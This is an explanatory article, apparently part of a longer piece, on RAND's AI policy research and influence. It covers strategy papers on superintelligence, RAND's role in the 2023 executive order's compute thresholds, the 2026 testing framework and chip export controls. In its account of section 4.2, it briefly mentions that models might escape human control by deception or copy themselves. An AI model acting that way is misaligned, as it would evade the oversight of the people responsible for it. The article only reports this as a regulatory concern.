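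However, games are weak evidence about the world. The designers decide what the AI in a scenario can do, so nobody can learn from a game how likely the crisis is or whether the players' response would work. If the designers write a crisis in which the government lacks some ability, most players will recommend acquiring it. Repeating a game shows whether different groups give the same advice, and 26 games are a better test of this than four. But people who accept an invitation to a RAND exercise on AI may already take the subject more seriously than other officials do.

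RAND also has a war game, Camp(ai)gn, about fighting with AI. In August 2026 it published its first observations from the game on how AI might affect a conflict between the United States and China, according to RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*. This subject is closer to those the Air Force paid RAND to study in the 1950s.

### Strategies for an uncertain future

RAND's most ambitious AI study of 2026, published on September 15, concerned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Clark (2026) describes it in detail in *Import AI 473*. Jack Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he has a stake in the subject, but he also thinks the government spends too little on safety.

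RAND researchers compare seven strategies the United States could adopt for AI. It could dominate AI and suppress its rivals, develop it jointly with a group of countries that includes China, or prepare society for it through voluntary safety measures and better emergency planning. It could seek a worldwide halt that every country can verify, or stop its own most advanced work and use force if necessary to stop everyone else's. If prevention failed, it could build protected settlements where some people might survive. The seventh strategy is to speed up AI development and trust markets to make AI safe.

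The best strategy depends on five unknowns: whether the danger is close, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can restrain themselves, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether a government can suppress a rival's program. For example, a halt makes sense only if countries can restrain themselves, and stopping others by force requires that suppression work.

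This part of RAND's AI research most resembles systems analysis, since it compares real alternatives under stated assumptions. But RAND's researchers use verbal argument rather than calculation to judge which conditions favor which strategy. Even if each of the five uncertainties had only two possible answers, comparing seven strategies across all 32 possible futures would take 224 estimates of success. Wohlstetter's team could calculate bombers lost and dollars spent, but there is no comparable unit for measuring the survival of human control.

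The authors therefore recommend a strategy they call Freedom of Action, which aims to keep as many choices open as possible. The government would invest in AI safety, learn to monitor the largest computing centers, develop ways to verify agreements, and plan for emergencies. Matheny's example of decision-making under deep uncertainty followed the same reasoning. Monitoring computing power, for instance, would help both to enforce a treaty and to judge a rival's progress.

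Keeping options open costs money, and Clark thinks the paper's main lesson is that a great deal of it is needed. A secretary of defense with a fixed budget would still have to decide which measures to buy first. He might also lose some options without choosing to give them up, because a company can finish a dangerous model while the government is still improving its ability to stop it.

Two other papers from 2026 borrow more openly from nuclear strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to get through the arrival of artificial general intelligence without disaster, whichever country leads. It draws on the conditions that made the Cold War's nuclear rivalry more stable, and calls for AI infrastructure that can survive attack and for defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.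 The strategy resembles Wohlstetter's idea of a second-strike force.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to model a race between the United States and China. In a simple game of this kind, suppose each country can race or slow down, and values the outcome at 4 if both slow down, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, then slowing down is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds.

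In this game both countries prefer to slow down together, but each will race unless it trusts the other fairly well. Inspections that raise trust could solve the problem. If one number changes, so that racing alone is worth 5, racing is better whatever the rival does, and trust no longer helps. The policy depends on whether a government values winning alone more than mutual restraint, and nobody can measure that preference in Washington or Beijing. Nuclear strategists had the same problem, although they could more easily estimate the destruction each side would suffer.

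Another RAND paper rejects part of the older method. Systems analysis usually lets an analyst accept more of a bad result in exchange for enough of a good one. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should instead limit which strategies a government may consider, with ordinary trade-offs made only among those that remain. This avoids having to assign a value to human extinction, but someone must still decide how small a chance of catastrophe is acceptable, because ruling out every strategy that carries any chance of it might leave none.

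In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) stays closer to comparing costs with effects. He treats AI competition as a contest to accumulate benefits, minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country with a slightly weaker model could do better over time if it had fewer disasters. This gives an official who cares mainly about beating China a reason to spend money on safety.

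### Where RAND still compares costs, and what it cannot measure

RAND's researchers come closest to Wohlstetter's method when they study physical things. In a 2025 report on electricity for data centers, they found 66 barriers to expanding the American power supply, including slow permits and underused transmission lines. They estimated that removing these barriers could add between 92 and 297 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. The range is wide, but an official can see which measures might produce the most power and later compare the estimate with what utilities built.

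Another team asked how to protect essential workers in a pandemic before a vaccine exists. They considered a pathogen that spreads very quickly, one that spreads before symptoms appear, and one that persists in the environment. For each, they worked out the requirements and costs of masks, air cleaning, detection networks and protected spaces. They recommended larger stocks of masks and air cleaners for the first two, but only more research on protected spaces for the third. This is close to the original form of systems analysis, although the subject is biodefense and AI appears mainly as one reason to worry about such pandemics.

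A RAND study can include numbers without being a systems analysis. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 1,100 AI tools for biology and examined 57 of the most advanced. They put 13 in the highest category of concern and 15 in the next. These counts summarize expert judgments about what each tool can do, how easily someone could misuse it and who can get it. They help a funder decide which tools to examine first, but they do not measure how likely an attack is.

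RAND's experts do not always judge the danger to be high. Four of them examined six ways AI might cause a major war, including a sudden shift in power and bad advice from a machine, and concluded that none was likely to do so directly. They thought nuclear deterrence and leaders' usual caution in a crisis would still restrain governments. They relied on history to reach this conclusion, which the nuclear strategists usually could not do in their work.

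The analysts of the 1950s had no nuclear war between two nuclear powers to learn from, and they had to guess how many bombers the Soviet Union would have and how its leaders would use them. But they knew the range of an American bomber, the price of a runway and the effects of a bomb at different distances. They also had access to the people who held this information. According to RAND's history of its Air Force work (RAND, 1996), its staff visited depots and flight lines and collected data from aircraft manufacturers.

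AI researchers have better experimental evidence in one respect, since they can test a model thousands of times at little cost. But they don't know how abilities shown in a test translate into harm outside it, and a test may miss some of a model's abilities. Nevo says giving models tools and letting them act as agents revealed abilities that earlier evaluations had missed. Companies hold much of the other information, including how they train their models and who has tried to steal them, and RAND has no client that can order every company to provide it.

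AI also changes faster than bombers did. Wohlstetter's team could plan for the bombers of 1956 to 1961 because aircraft took years to build and the Air Force already knew which ones it would have. Mouton and colleagues published a careful comparison in January 2024, but companies had replaced the models they studied before most of the policies it might have informed could take effect.

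## RAND's part in the 2023 executive order on AI

RAND published most of its research on advanced AI after October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed the executive order that set the first federal reporting rules for frontier models. Any influence RAND had on the order came mainly through testimony, private proposals and help with drafting. RAND has acknowledged giving some help. The effect of that help is harder to establish, because many people inside and outside the White House wanted similar rules and the drafts are not public.

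### Testimony and a private proposal, March to September 2023

On March 8, 2023, Matheny gave the Senate Homeland Security Committee a list of eight actions. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), he was cautious about regulation, suggesting that the government consider a framework based on AI's risks and benefits and tracking where high-performance computing hardware went and how people used it. He also wanted watermarks to identify AI-generated text and images, and more spending on biodefense.

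Six weeks later, on April 19, his testimony to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was much more specific. It proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, to give the president powers over private industry for national defense. The choice of law mattered as much as the details because a president can use the act without waiting for Congress to pass a new law.

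On the same day, Alstott emailed the Omidyar Network a licensing plan he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff members. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the plan's purpose as persuading Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. RAND's president was therefore publicly asking for reports while one of his senior researchers was privately proposing licenses. A licensing rule would make a company wait for permission instead of letting it carry on once it had reported.

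Matheny presented the reporting proposal to the House Science Committee on June 22. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he also asked that developers assess risks before training a model and test it before release. He argued that these measures would help American companies, because government safety standards had led customers to trust American aircraft and medicines. Accidents had set back nuclear power, and he thought a major AI accident could set back AI in the same way.

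Politico reported that Matheny had recommended licensing to this committee. Neither his written testimony nor his opening statement, printed in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), mentions licenses, though he may have discussed them in answering members' questions. RAND continued to argue openly for regulation that summer. On August 17 it sent subscribers a newsletter, *To Regulate AI, Start with the Supply Chain* (2023), which used the leak of a Meta model as an example of the danger.

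In his September 19 testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), Alstott made six recommendations, four about AI and two about companies that make genetic material to order. The most demanding was an independent assessment of frontier models, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. A developer might have to hold back an unsafe model until it had fixed the problems. This would have worked in much the same way as licensing, though Alstott did not call it that.

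Each of these proposals needed a definition of "large." The table compares the limits in the testimony with those in the order.

| | Computing cluster | Training run | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April | More than 1,000 AI chips | More than 10^27 bit operations | More than 100 billion parameters |
| Matheny, June | More than 1,000 AI chips | More than 10^26 operations | More than 100 billion parameters |
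| Alstott, September | More than 10,000 advanced AI chips | More than 10^26 operations | None given |
| The order, October | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Tens of billions of parameters, as part of a definition |

Between April and June, Matheny probably changed the unit of his limit for training runs more than the limit itself. If a calculation with 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, then 10^27 bit operations come to about 6 × 10^25 calculations.

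### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act. Companies developing or planning to develop powerful general-purpose models had to report their training plans, who held the models' weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of their safety tests. Until the government's standards institute issued guidance on testing, these results included those of any tests of whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, or help people get biological weapons. Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

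The order defined the models it covered partly by whether they performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, such as helping amateurs make weapons or escaping human control by deception. A developer may not know whether its model meets this definition until training is finished, and it has a motive to decide that the model doesn't. But before training begins, it knows roughly how much computing power it will use. The order therefore required reporting on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until Commerce set its own technical conditions.

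A common rule of thumb shows what that meant. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. For a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the total is

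6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26,

which is just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, and the developer would not have to report. A model half the size could use twice as much data before reaching the same limit.

Alstott had told senators that 10^26 operations was several times more than anyone had used. This part of the order was written for the next generation of models, so most companies could ignore it when Biden signed.

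The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was a thousand times lower. A model with ten billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens would reach it. A specialized model can be dangerous in its field while costing far less to train than a general one. None of the RAND testimony included a separate biological threshold.

The White House's limit for clusters was also much looser than those from RAND, where Alstott had suggested 10,000 chips and Matheny 1,000. The White House set it at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, and about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the cluster would need around 100,000 of them. With lower-precision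 numbers, it might need half as many or fewer.

Critics of licensing feared that it would protect the largest companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would burden companies that already had vast resources and leave smaller ones alone. The order's threshold fits his argument fairly well, since a start-up that used a tenth as much computing power had nothing to report. Filing reports also costs little compared with a training run above the threshold.

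A compute threshold also becomes outdated, because it measures the computation used to train a model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. The order required the Commerce Department to update the threshold as needed, but that depended on someone noticing each time it was out of date. The reporting requirement also gave the government no power to block a release, so a company could disclose an alarming test result and release the model the next day.

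### The recorded meeting and what RAND confirmed

In mid-December 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in the order. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), a newsletter interview with Bordelon, reports that he had obtained a recording of a RAND meeting at which some employees objected to the organization's work on AI.

RAND's own statements are the firmest evidence of its part in the order. Senator Cruz's letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) cites Bordelon's article for Matheny's admission, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND was helping the White House draft it. Matheny presumably said this at the recorded meeting. The head of an institute may exaggerate its influence to his staff, but a RAND spokesman then told Politico that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, even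 though playing down any involvement would have been easier at the time.

The claim that RAND did more than this rests on Politico's reporting. According to Cruz's letter, Politico reported that Alstott and others at RAND supplied "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4, which covers safety and security. No such draft has become public, so it is unclear whether officials adopted any RAND drafts almost unchanged or rewrote them.

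Some later accounts claimed more than the evidence supports. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) says that RAND's work included drafting the final documents, which even Cruz did not claim, though he had good reason to emphasize RAND's role.

Liberty Nation quotes the harshest criticism, from an AI researcher whom Politico did not name. The researcher argued that a think tank gives technical assistance when it helps an administration carry out its own priorities, but that RAND was running an "influence operation" because it had been the first to recommend key provisions. By this standard, Wohlstetter's team was running one too, since it persuaded the Air Force to consider a question about surprise attack that the Air Force had not asked. The criticism is stronger if the White House had not planned such rules before RAND suggested them.

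Sella Nevo, who then led RAND's Meselson Center, thought Politico's tone was conspiratorial. He told VentureBeat that RAND had given policymakers research and analysis for decades, and that neither he nor his center had been directly involved in the order or known about it. He pointed out that companies had promised to protect model weights in voluntary commitments to the White House, months before his team's report on the subject. His denial covers only himself and his center. Matheny and Alstott co-authored that report, and Politico linked Alstott to the drafts.

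Bordelon did not think the closeness was improper in itself. He told Schreckinger that it was not necessarily unusual for people to move from the White House to a think tank that still advised it. He was more concerned about the researchers' ties to effective altruism and its donors.

### Cruz's claim about Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz also wrote in his letter that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's September testimony. Anyone can check this claim without a recording or an unnamed source. The table sets each recommendation beside the closest clause in section 4 of the order.

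| Alstott's recommendation | Closest clause in the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Require owners to report large clusters and secure them, and to check customers who run very large computations | 4.2(a)(ii): owners report clusters. 4.2(c) and (d): Commerce proposes reports and identity checks for foreign customers only | Partial |
| Require developers to protect frontier models from theft and leaks | 4.2(a)(i): developers report their security measures, with no minimum standard | Partial |
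| Require independent assessments, with unsafe models held back | 4.2(a)(i)(C): developers report results of their own tests, but nobody outside has to approve a release | Partial |
| Create a legal safe harbor for sharing safety and security problems | None | Absent |
| Require gene-synthesis companies and makers of synthesis machines to check their customers | 4.4(b): a framework encourages customer screening, and federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow it | Partial |
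| Require screening of genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | 4.4(b): the same framework sets criteria and tools for screening, with no set length | Partial |

None of the six fully matches. Cruz was right that the order covered most of Alstott's subjects, but it usually replaced his requirements with something weaker. Alstott wanted developers to secure their models, but the order only required them to describe their security. He wanted all gene-synthesis companies to screen orders, but the White House only encouraged screening, through federal research money.

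The match on independent assessment is the weakest of the five. The order directed the standards institute to write guidelines for testing and the Energy Department to develop its own tools for evaluating models. But it left out the main points of Alstott's recommendation, which were outside review and the power to delay a release. It also did not require licenses, which one of the people who helped with it had wanted.

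Some of the weakening probably reflects the limits of an executive order. Biden could use the Defense Production Act to collect information, and he could attach conditions to research grants, but a full licensing system would almost certainly have needed a law from Congress.

Cruz would have had a stronger case if he had cited Matheny's testimony. In April, Matheny named the Defense Production Act and said that clusters, training runs and models should be reported. In June, he gave the figure of 10^26 operations. These are the main elements of section 4.2, and all were public at least four months before Biden signed the order. A White House official could have taken them from the testimony without speaking to RAND.

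### Who else wanted these rules

By the time Alstott testified, the White House had been working on AI for months. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico profile from the week of the signing, describes how Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work. In May 2023 the White House asked the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic to suggest rules within a month. Reed's office then worked with the companies on the voluntary commitments announced in July, which included outside testing of new models. Reed also chaired meetings of senior officials on AI, scheduled three times a week. Biden asked his cabinet to study how to classify the power of new models, and a compute threshold is one way to do that.

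Reed's interests help show which parts of the order needed an adviser like RAND. He worried most about whether people could tell what was real, and said he lost sleep over voice cloning. The order's watermarking provisions match a suggestion Matheny made in March, but Reed hardly needed RAND to think of them. He also cared about homemade biological weapons, though he said he was just as worried about scammers. The detailed rules on training runs and gene synthesis look more like the work of security specialists.

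The White House had such specialists of its own, including Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had hired there to work on AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner. Matheny and Alstott had worked in the same offices until 2022. Some of their later recommendations may have begun as discussions inside the government. If so, the order and the testimony resemble each other because they share an origin.

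Companies also wanted some of these rules. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold, as Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’* reported. Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed licensing in June because he thought it looked like picking winners. A rule that required companies to report, but not to get permission, avoided the dispute over licensing.

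Other advisers made proposals very close to RAND's. In July, CNAS (2023) recommended setting thresholds for frontier models, tracking the data centers that could train them, and requiring minimum security and customer checks. These measures make up most of the first recommendation that Alstott presented two months later. CNAS is not a fully independent source, because Open Philanthropy had also funded some of its AI research and specialists in a field this small read each other's work. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that developers of advanced models register with an independent oversight body and get licenses. Their framework, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, was tougher than anything in the order.

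These ideas had reached the Senate before Alstott testified there. In his opening remarks, printed in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Mitt Romney said others had already suggested to him that experts test models before release and that powerful chips be tracked. Some of what senators had heard by September may have come from Alstott himself, who had been sharing his plan with congressional staff since the spring.

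A match between testimony and the order is weak evidence of a witness's influence, because witnesses often recommend what officials are already preparing to do. Another witness at the June House hearing, the venture capitalist Shahin Farshchi, urged Congress to fund a national computing resource for AI researchers, and Biden's order told the National Science Foundation to start a pilot version. Nobody accuses Farshchi of writing the order, because a federal task force had already spent more than a year planning the resource.

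The 10^26 threshold is better evidence of RAND's influence than the testing requirement. Many people wanted companies to test models before release, but Matheny gave Congress this specific number four months before it appeared in the order. It is still only moderate evidence, because officials who wanted a round number slightly above the compute used to train the largest existing models had few to choose from. European negotiators considered the same problem that year and settled on 10^25. The order also contains numbers that do not appear in RAND's testimony, including the biological threshold. RAND may have suggested these privately, or government scientists may have worked them out.

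RAND probably affected the form of the reporting rule more than the decision to have one. Reed and Biden wanted to act, companies were willing to accept some oversight, and Congress was moving slowly, so an adviser who could offer a suitable law, a list of things to report and a threshold would have been very useful. This influence falls short of Kaplan's standard, though a White House draft from before RAND's involvement could change that judgment.

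If Politico's account is right, RAND's staff were also more directly involved in writing policy than most of its analysts were in the 1950s. The closest precedent is Daniel Ellsberg's work on nuclear war guidance in 1961. Unlike Ellsberg's text, which was secret, Biden's order was public, but RAND's part in it became known only because someone recorded a meeting.

### Revocation and the testing framework of 2026

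President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later Trump signed another order directing senior officials to end Biden's measures for regulating advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

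Biden could create the reporting requirement quickly because he did not need Congress, but this also meant that Trump could remove it without Congress. RAND researchers Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra had pointed out this risk in an April 2024 paper on AI and disinformation, which Cruz quotes in his letter. They recommended that Congress consider more permanent legislation.

The Trump administration returned to the subject after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. In the spring of 2026, officials considered requiring government tests before companies could release such models. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to drug approval, as the AI advocacy group Encode noted at the time.

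Trump's order of June 2, 2026, was milder. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes it as a cybersecurity measure on its face. The order directed agencies to strengthen their own systems, evaluate models' hacking abilities and set up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the government's cybersecurity agency and others 60 days to act on the secure release of frontier models (text published by CNAS, 2026).

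Developers could volunteer to give the government a new model up to 30 days early. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* counts the 30 days from public release, while McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, counts them from when other partners get access. The difference can be large because many organizations can have access to a model before its public release. Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected partners, and on the day of the order it said it was adding another 150 organizations, according to Fortune (2026).

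Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. White House adviser David Sacks rejected the comparison with drug approval and said the order expressly forbade new licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

Trump's framework is closer to parts of Alstott's testimony than Biden's order was. Officials can examine the model itself before its release, whereas Biden's order gave them only the company's account of its tests. The clearinghouse also partly resembles the information-sharing system that Alstott recommended and Biden's order left out. Alstott, however, wanted companies to share problems with their AI systems as well as flaws in other software. The administration had a reason to want these measures after Mythos and did not need RAND's help to arrive at them.

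## Think-tank research and the US limits on chip exports

RAND's part in the 2023 order is hard to judge, but think tanks' role in an earlier policy is better documented. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Analysts at CSET had been writing about such limits since 2020. Some of them then helped design the policy as White House officials, and a few have since described on the record how they did it.

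### Why chips are a point of control

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialized chips, which few firms can produce. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on five companies that make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking machines: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

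Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, saw an opportunity in China's reliance on chipmaking machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories, but they thought that developing or maintaining advanced ones would be nearly impossible for the foreseeable future without those machines.

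*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) developed this into a policy. Khan noted that only 8 percent of an early round of Chinese subsidies had gone to machines and materials, so even a successful Chinese factory would probably still need foreign machines and materials. He arranged the policy options in a decision tree. They ranged from controlling only lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, to controlling access to chips through cloud computing. He also included an appendix on the profits that companies would lose. This approach is closer to systems analysis than much of RAND's work on AI.

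Khan wanted the United States and its allies to refuse export licenses for the most advanced chipmaking machines and some key materials. China would then have to keep importing its best chips, and the allies could deny them to particular users, such as the military or a nuclear weapons program. But he advised governments to "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses," and to avoid acting alone where another country could supply the same product. His plan depended on continued chip sales, because a threat to cut off China's supply would work only while China was still buying from the allies.

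### What the October 2022 controls restricted

The Commerce Department's rule required a license to sell China high-performance chips, especially those for AI, or the equipment to make advanced chips, and the department would normally refuse to grant one. The rule applied even to chips that foreign companies made with American technology, which in practice meant all advanced chips. It also restricted American citizens and green card holders from helping China's advanced chip industry. Ambrose (2022) reported in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* that companies had to suspend some activities in China immediately.

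*A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called the controls the broadest of their kind in decades. They went further than Khan had advised. Chinese companies lost access to the best AI chips even for commercial uses, and the United States acted before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to join. Both countries reached an agreement with the United States in January 2023.

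In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Martijn Rasser of CNAS and Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer, thought the administration had got the scope and timing right and conceded only "some flaws" (Rasser and Wolf, 2022). An analysis from CNAS (2023) a few weeks later was more doubtful about the long term, because other countries might not impose similar limits and China might eventually build its own machines. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* pointed to the cost to American firms, which fund new technology partly from the sales they would lose.

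Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the chip export limits. Ambrose calls Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, an architect of the policy. Semafor, as quoted in the Washington Examiner, called Ben Buchanan "one of the key architects." The Wire China (2025), which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, gives a leading role to Tarun Chhabra, who got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. These accounts are compatible, since Sullivan had the authority and the other two worked under him. Buchanan and Chhabra had both come from CSET.

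### From CSET's papers to a government rule

According to The Wire China, Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan co-wrote reports at CSET that called for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 all three were working for Biden, as was Matheny, and they had been told during the presidential transition to start on controls for the equipment. Chris McGuire, who had led research for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, joined them. Congress had created the commission, which recommended export controls in its 2021 report.

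The instructions show that someone senior in the incoming administration already wanted controls on chipmaking machines, but it isn't clear whether CSET's papers had persuaded that person. The group then extended the plan to AI chips, with Sullivan's backing.

Buchanan describes the same process in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview. He had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that the United States should worry less about who had the most data and more about who had the most computing power. He says in the interview that "the theory was worked out long before" the group reached the White House, and that getting the government to act was harder. When he made a point in one meeting, someone replied that Professor Buchanan had worked out the theory but the people in the room were dealing with practice.

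The practical difficulty was deciding which chips to ban. The 2022 rule blocked Nvidia's two best chips, so the company designed slightly weaker ones for China, which Commerce later found to have "nearly comparable" ability to train models, as CSIS (2025) recounts. Commerce banned those too in October 2023. Buchanan now says he would have used the 2023 measure of performance from the start.

McGuire's explanation is the most interesting for a comparison with the Cold War. He had worked on nuclear arms control and negotiated with Russia before he moved to AI, which he expected to be the strategic technology of the coming century. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he says the group theorized that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power. McGuire thought this likely but far from certain, and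 he supported the controls because he expected them to be worthwhile either way. RAND's decision-making under deep uncertainty rests on the same reasoning.

Buchanan and McGuire are proud of the policy and have a reason to overstate their part in it, but their accounts match the dates of the published papers and what other officials told The Wire China. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who was not one of CSET's authors, told the magazine that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on this subject.

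RAND's claim to some of the credit is weaker. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls." He presumably meant that month's update. Officials had argued over it for months, and the White House and three departments had overruled a Commerce proposal to keep allowing a chip about as good as the ones Nvidia had designed for China. No public document shows which RAND analysis they used, or whether it changed anyone's position.

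### Huawei, Taiwan and other advisers

Trump's first administration had already done much of the legal work. In 2019 it tried to cut off Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, from American technology. Suppliers got around the limits by shipping goods from other countries. In 2020 the administration extended its rule to foreign products made with American technology, which stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei. McGuire says Biden's team took this legal method, which had blocked all chips to one company, and used it to block certain chips to a whole country. Trump's officials had also pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, so CSET was not the only one with that idea either.

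Other advisers agreed. A White House supply-chain review in June 2021 recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Global Compliance News, although former CSET staff were by then working in the White House. CNAS also urged the government to deepen such controls with allies.

Concern about China's military would have been reason enough for some officials. Buchanan says the administration justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and that nobody had to believe in artificial general intelligence to support them. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China sent warships and almost 200 aircraft toward the island and fired missiles into the surrounding waters. A former official told The Wire China that the crisis made it easier to act. But Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, so the crisis probably affected their timing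 more than their content.

Without CSET, the United States would probably still have restricted some chipmaking machines, since it had begun to do so under Trump. It is less likely that the government would have cut off a whole country's supply of the best AI chips a month before the release of ChatGPT, when few people in Washington were thinking about AI. The former analysts seem to have made the most difference to the chip ban, even though Khan's 2021 paper had advised against such a broad one. CSET's influence therefore came more from the people it had brought together than from its recommendations.

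### The January 2025 rule and sales to China

On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a separate rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Unlike the 2022 controls, which were about China, it required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for friendly countries. It also covered the weights of some models and set security standards for data centers that imported the chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Sullivan said the rule would make smuggling and remote access harder. Nvidia complained of a "regulatory morass."

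Buchanan defended this rule after he left government, arguing in *'Nvidia has done just fine'* (Combs, 2025) that if the United States has such a large advantage in computing power, it should be careful where it sends it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and removed most of it in November 2026. Between those dates, McGuire complained that the administration had not replaced it.

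Some press accounts confuse the two policies. The Washington Examiner credits Buchanan with helping to restrict chip sales to China and then says that Trump "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports." Trump rescinded the worldwide rule, but the controls on China remain, although he has allowed exceptions to them.

These exceptions have been erratic. In April 2025 the administration blocked the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. That summer it allowed sales again in return for 15 percent of the proceeds, and in December it agreed to let China buy the much more powerful H200. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought strict controls had helped Huawei catch up, according to *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up* in Tom's Hardware.

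Most of the think-tank experts who commented disagreed with him. CNAS (2025) granted that sales might keep Chinese engineers dependent on Nvidia's software but still opposed them. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator called the H200 decision "a disaster" in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. Samuel Hammond of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had already written a report on smuggling that criticized Nvidia, and Nvidia asked him for a meeting within an hour.

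### Remote access and the bills before Congress

Chinese companies could also rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. Early in 2026 McGuire said that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, could legally train its next model entirely on an American company's cloud. A Commerce rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closes part of this gap. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

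"Significant" means a combined performance rating above 12 million. The rating multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 manages about 1,000 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so it rates about 16,000, and the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

That is less than a hundredth of the cluster size at which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report, and not far from the 1,000 chips Matheny had suggested to the Senate.

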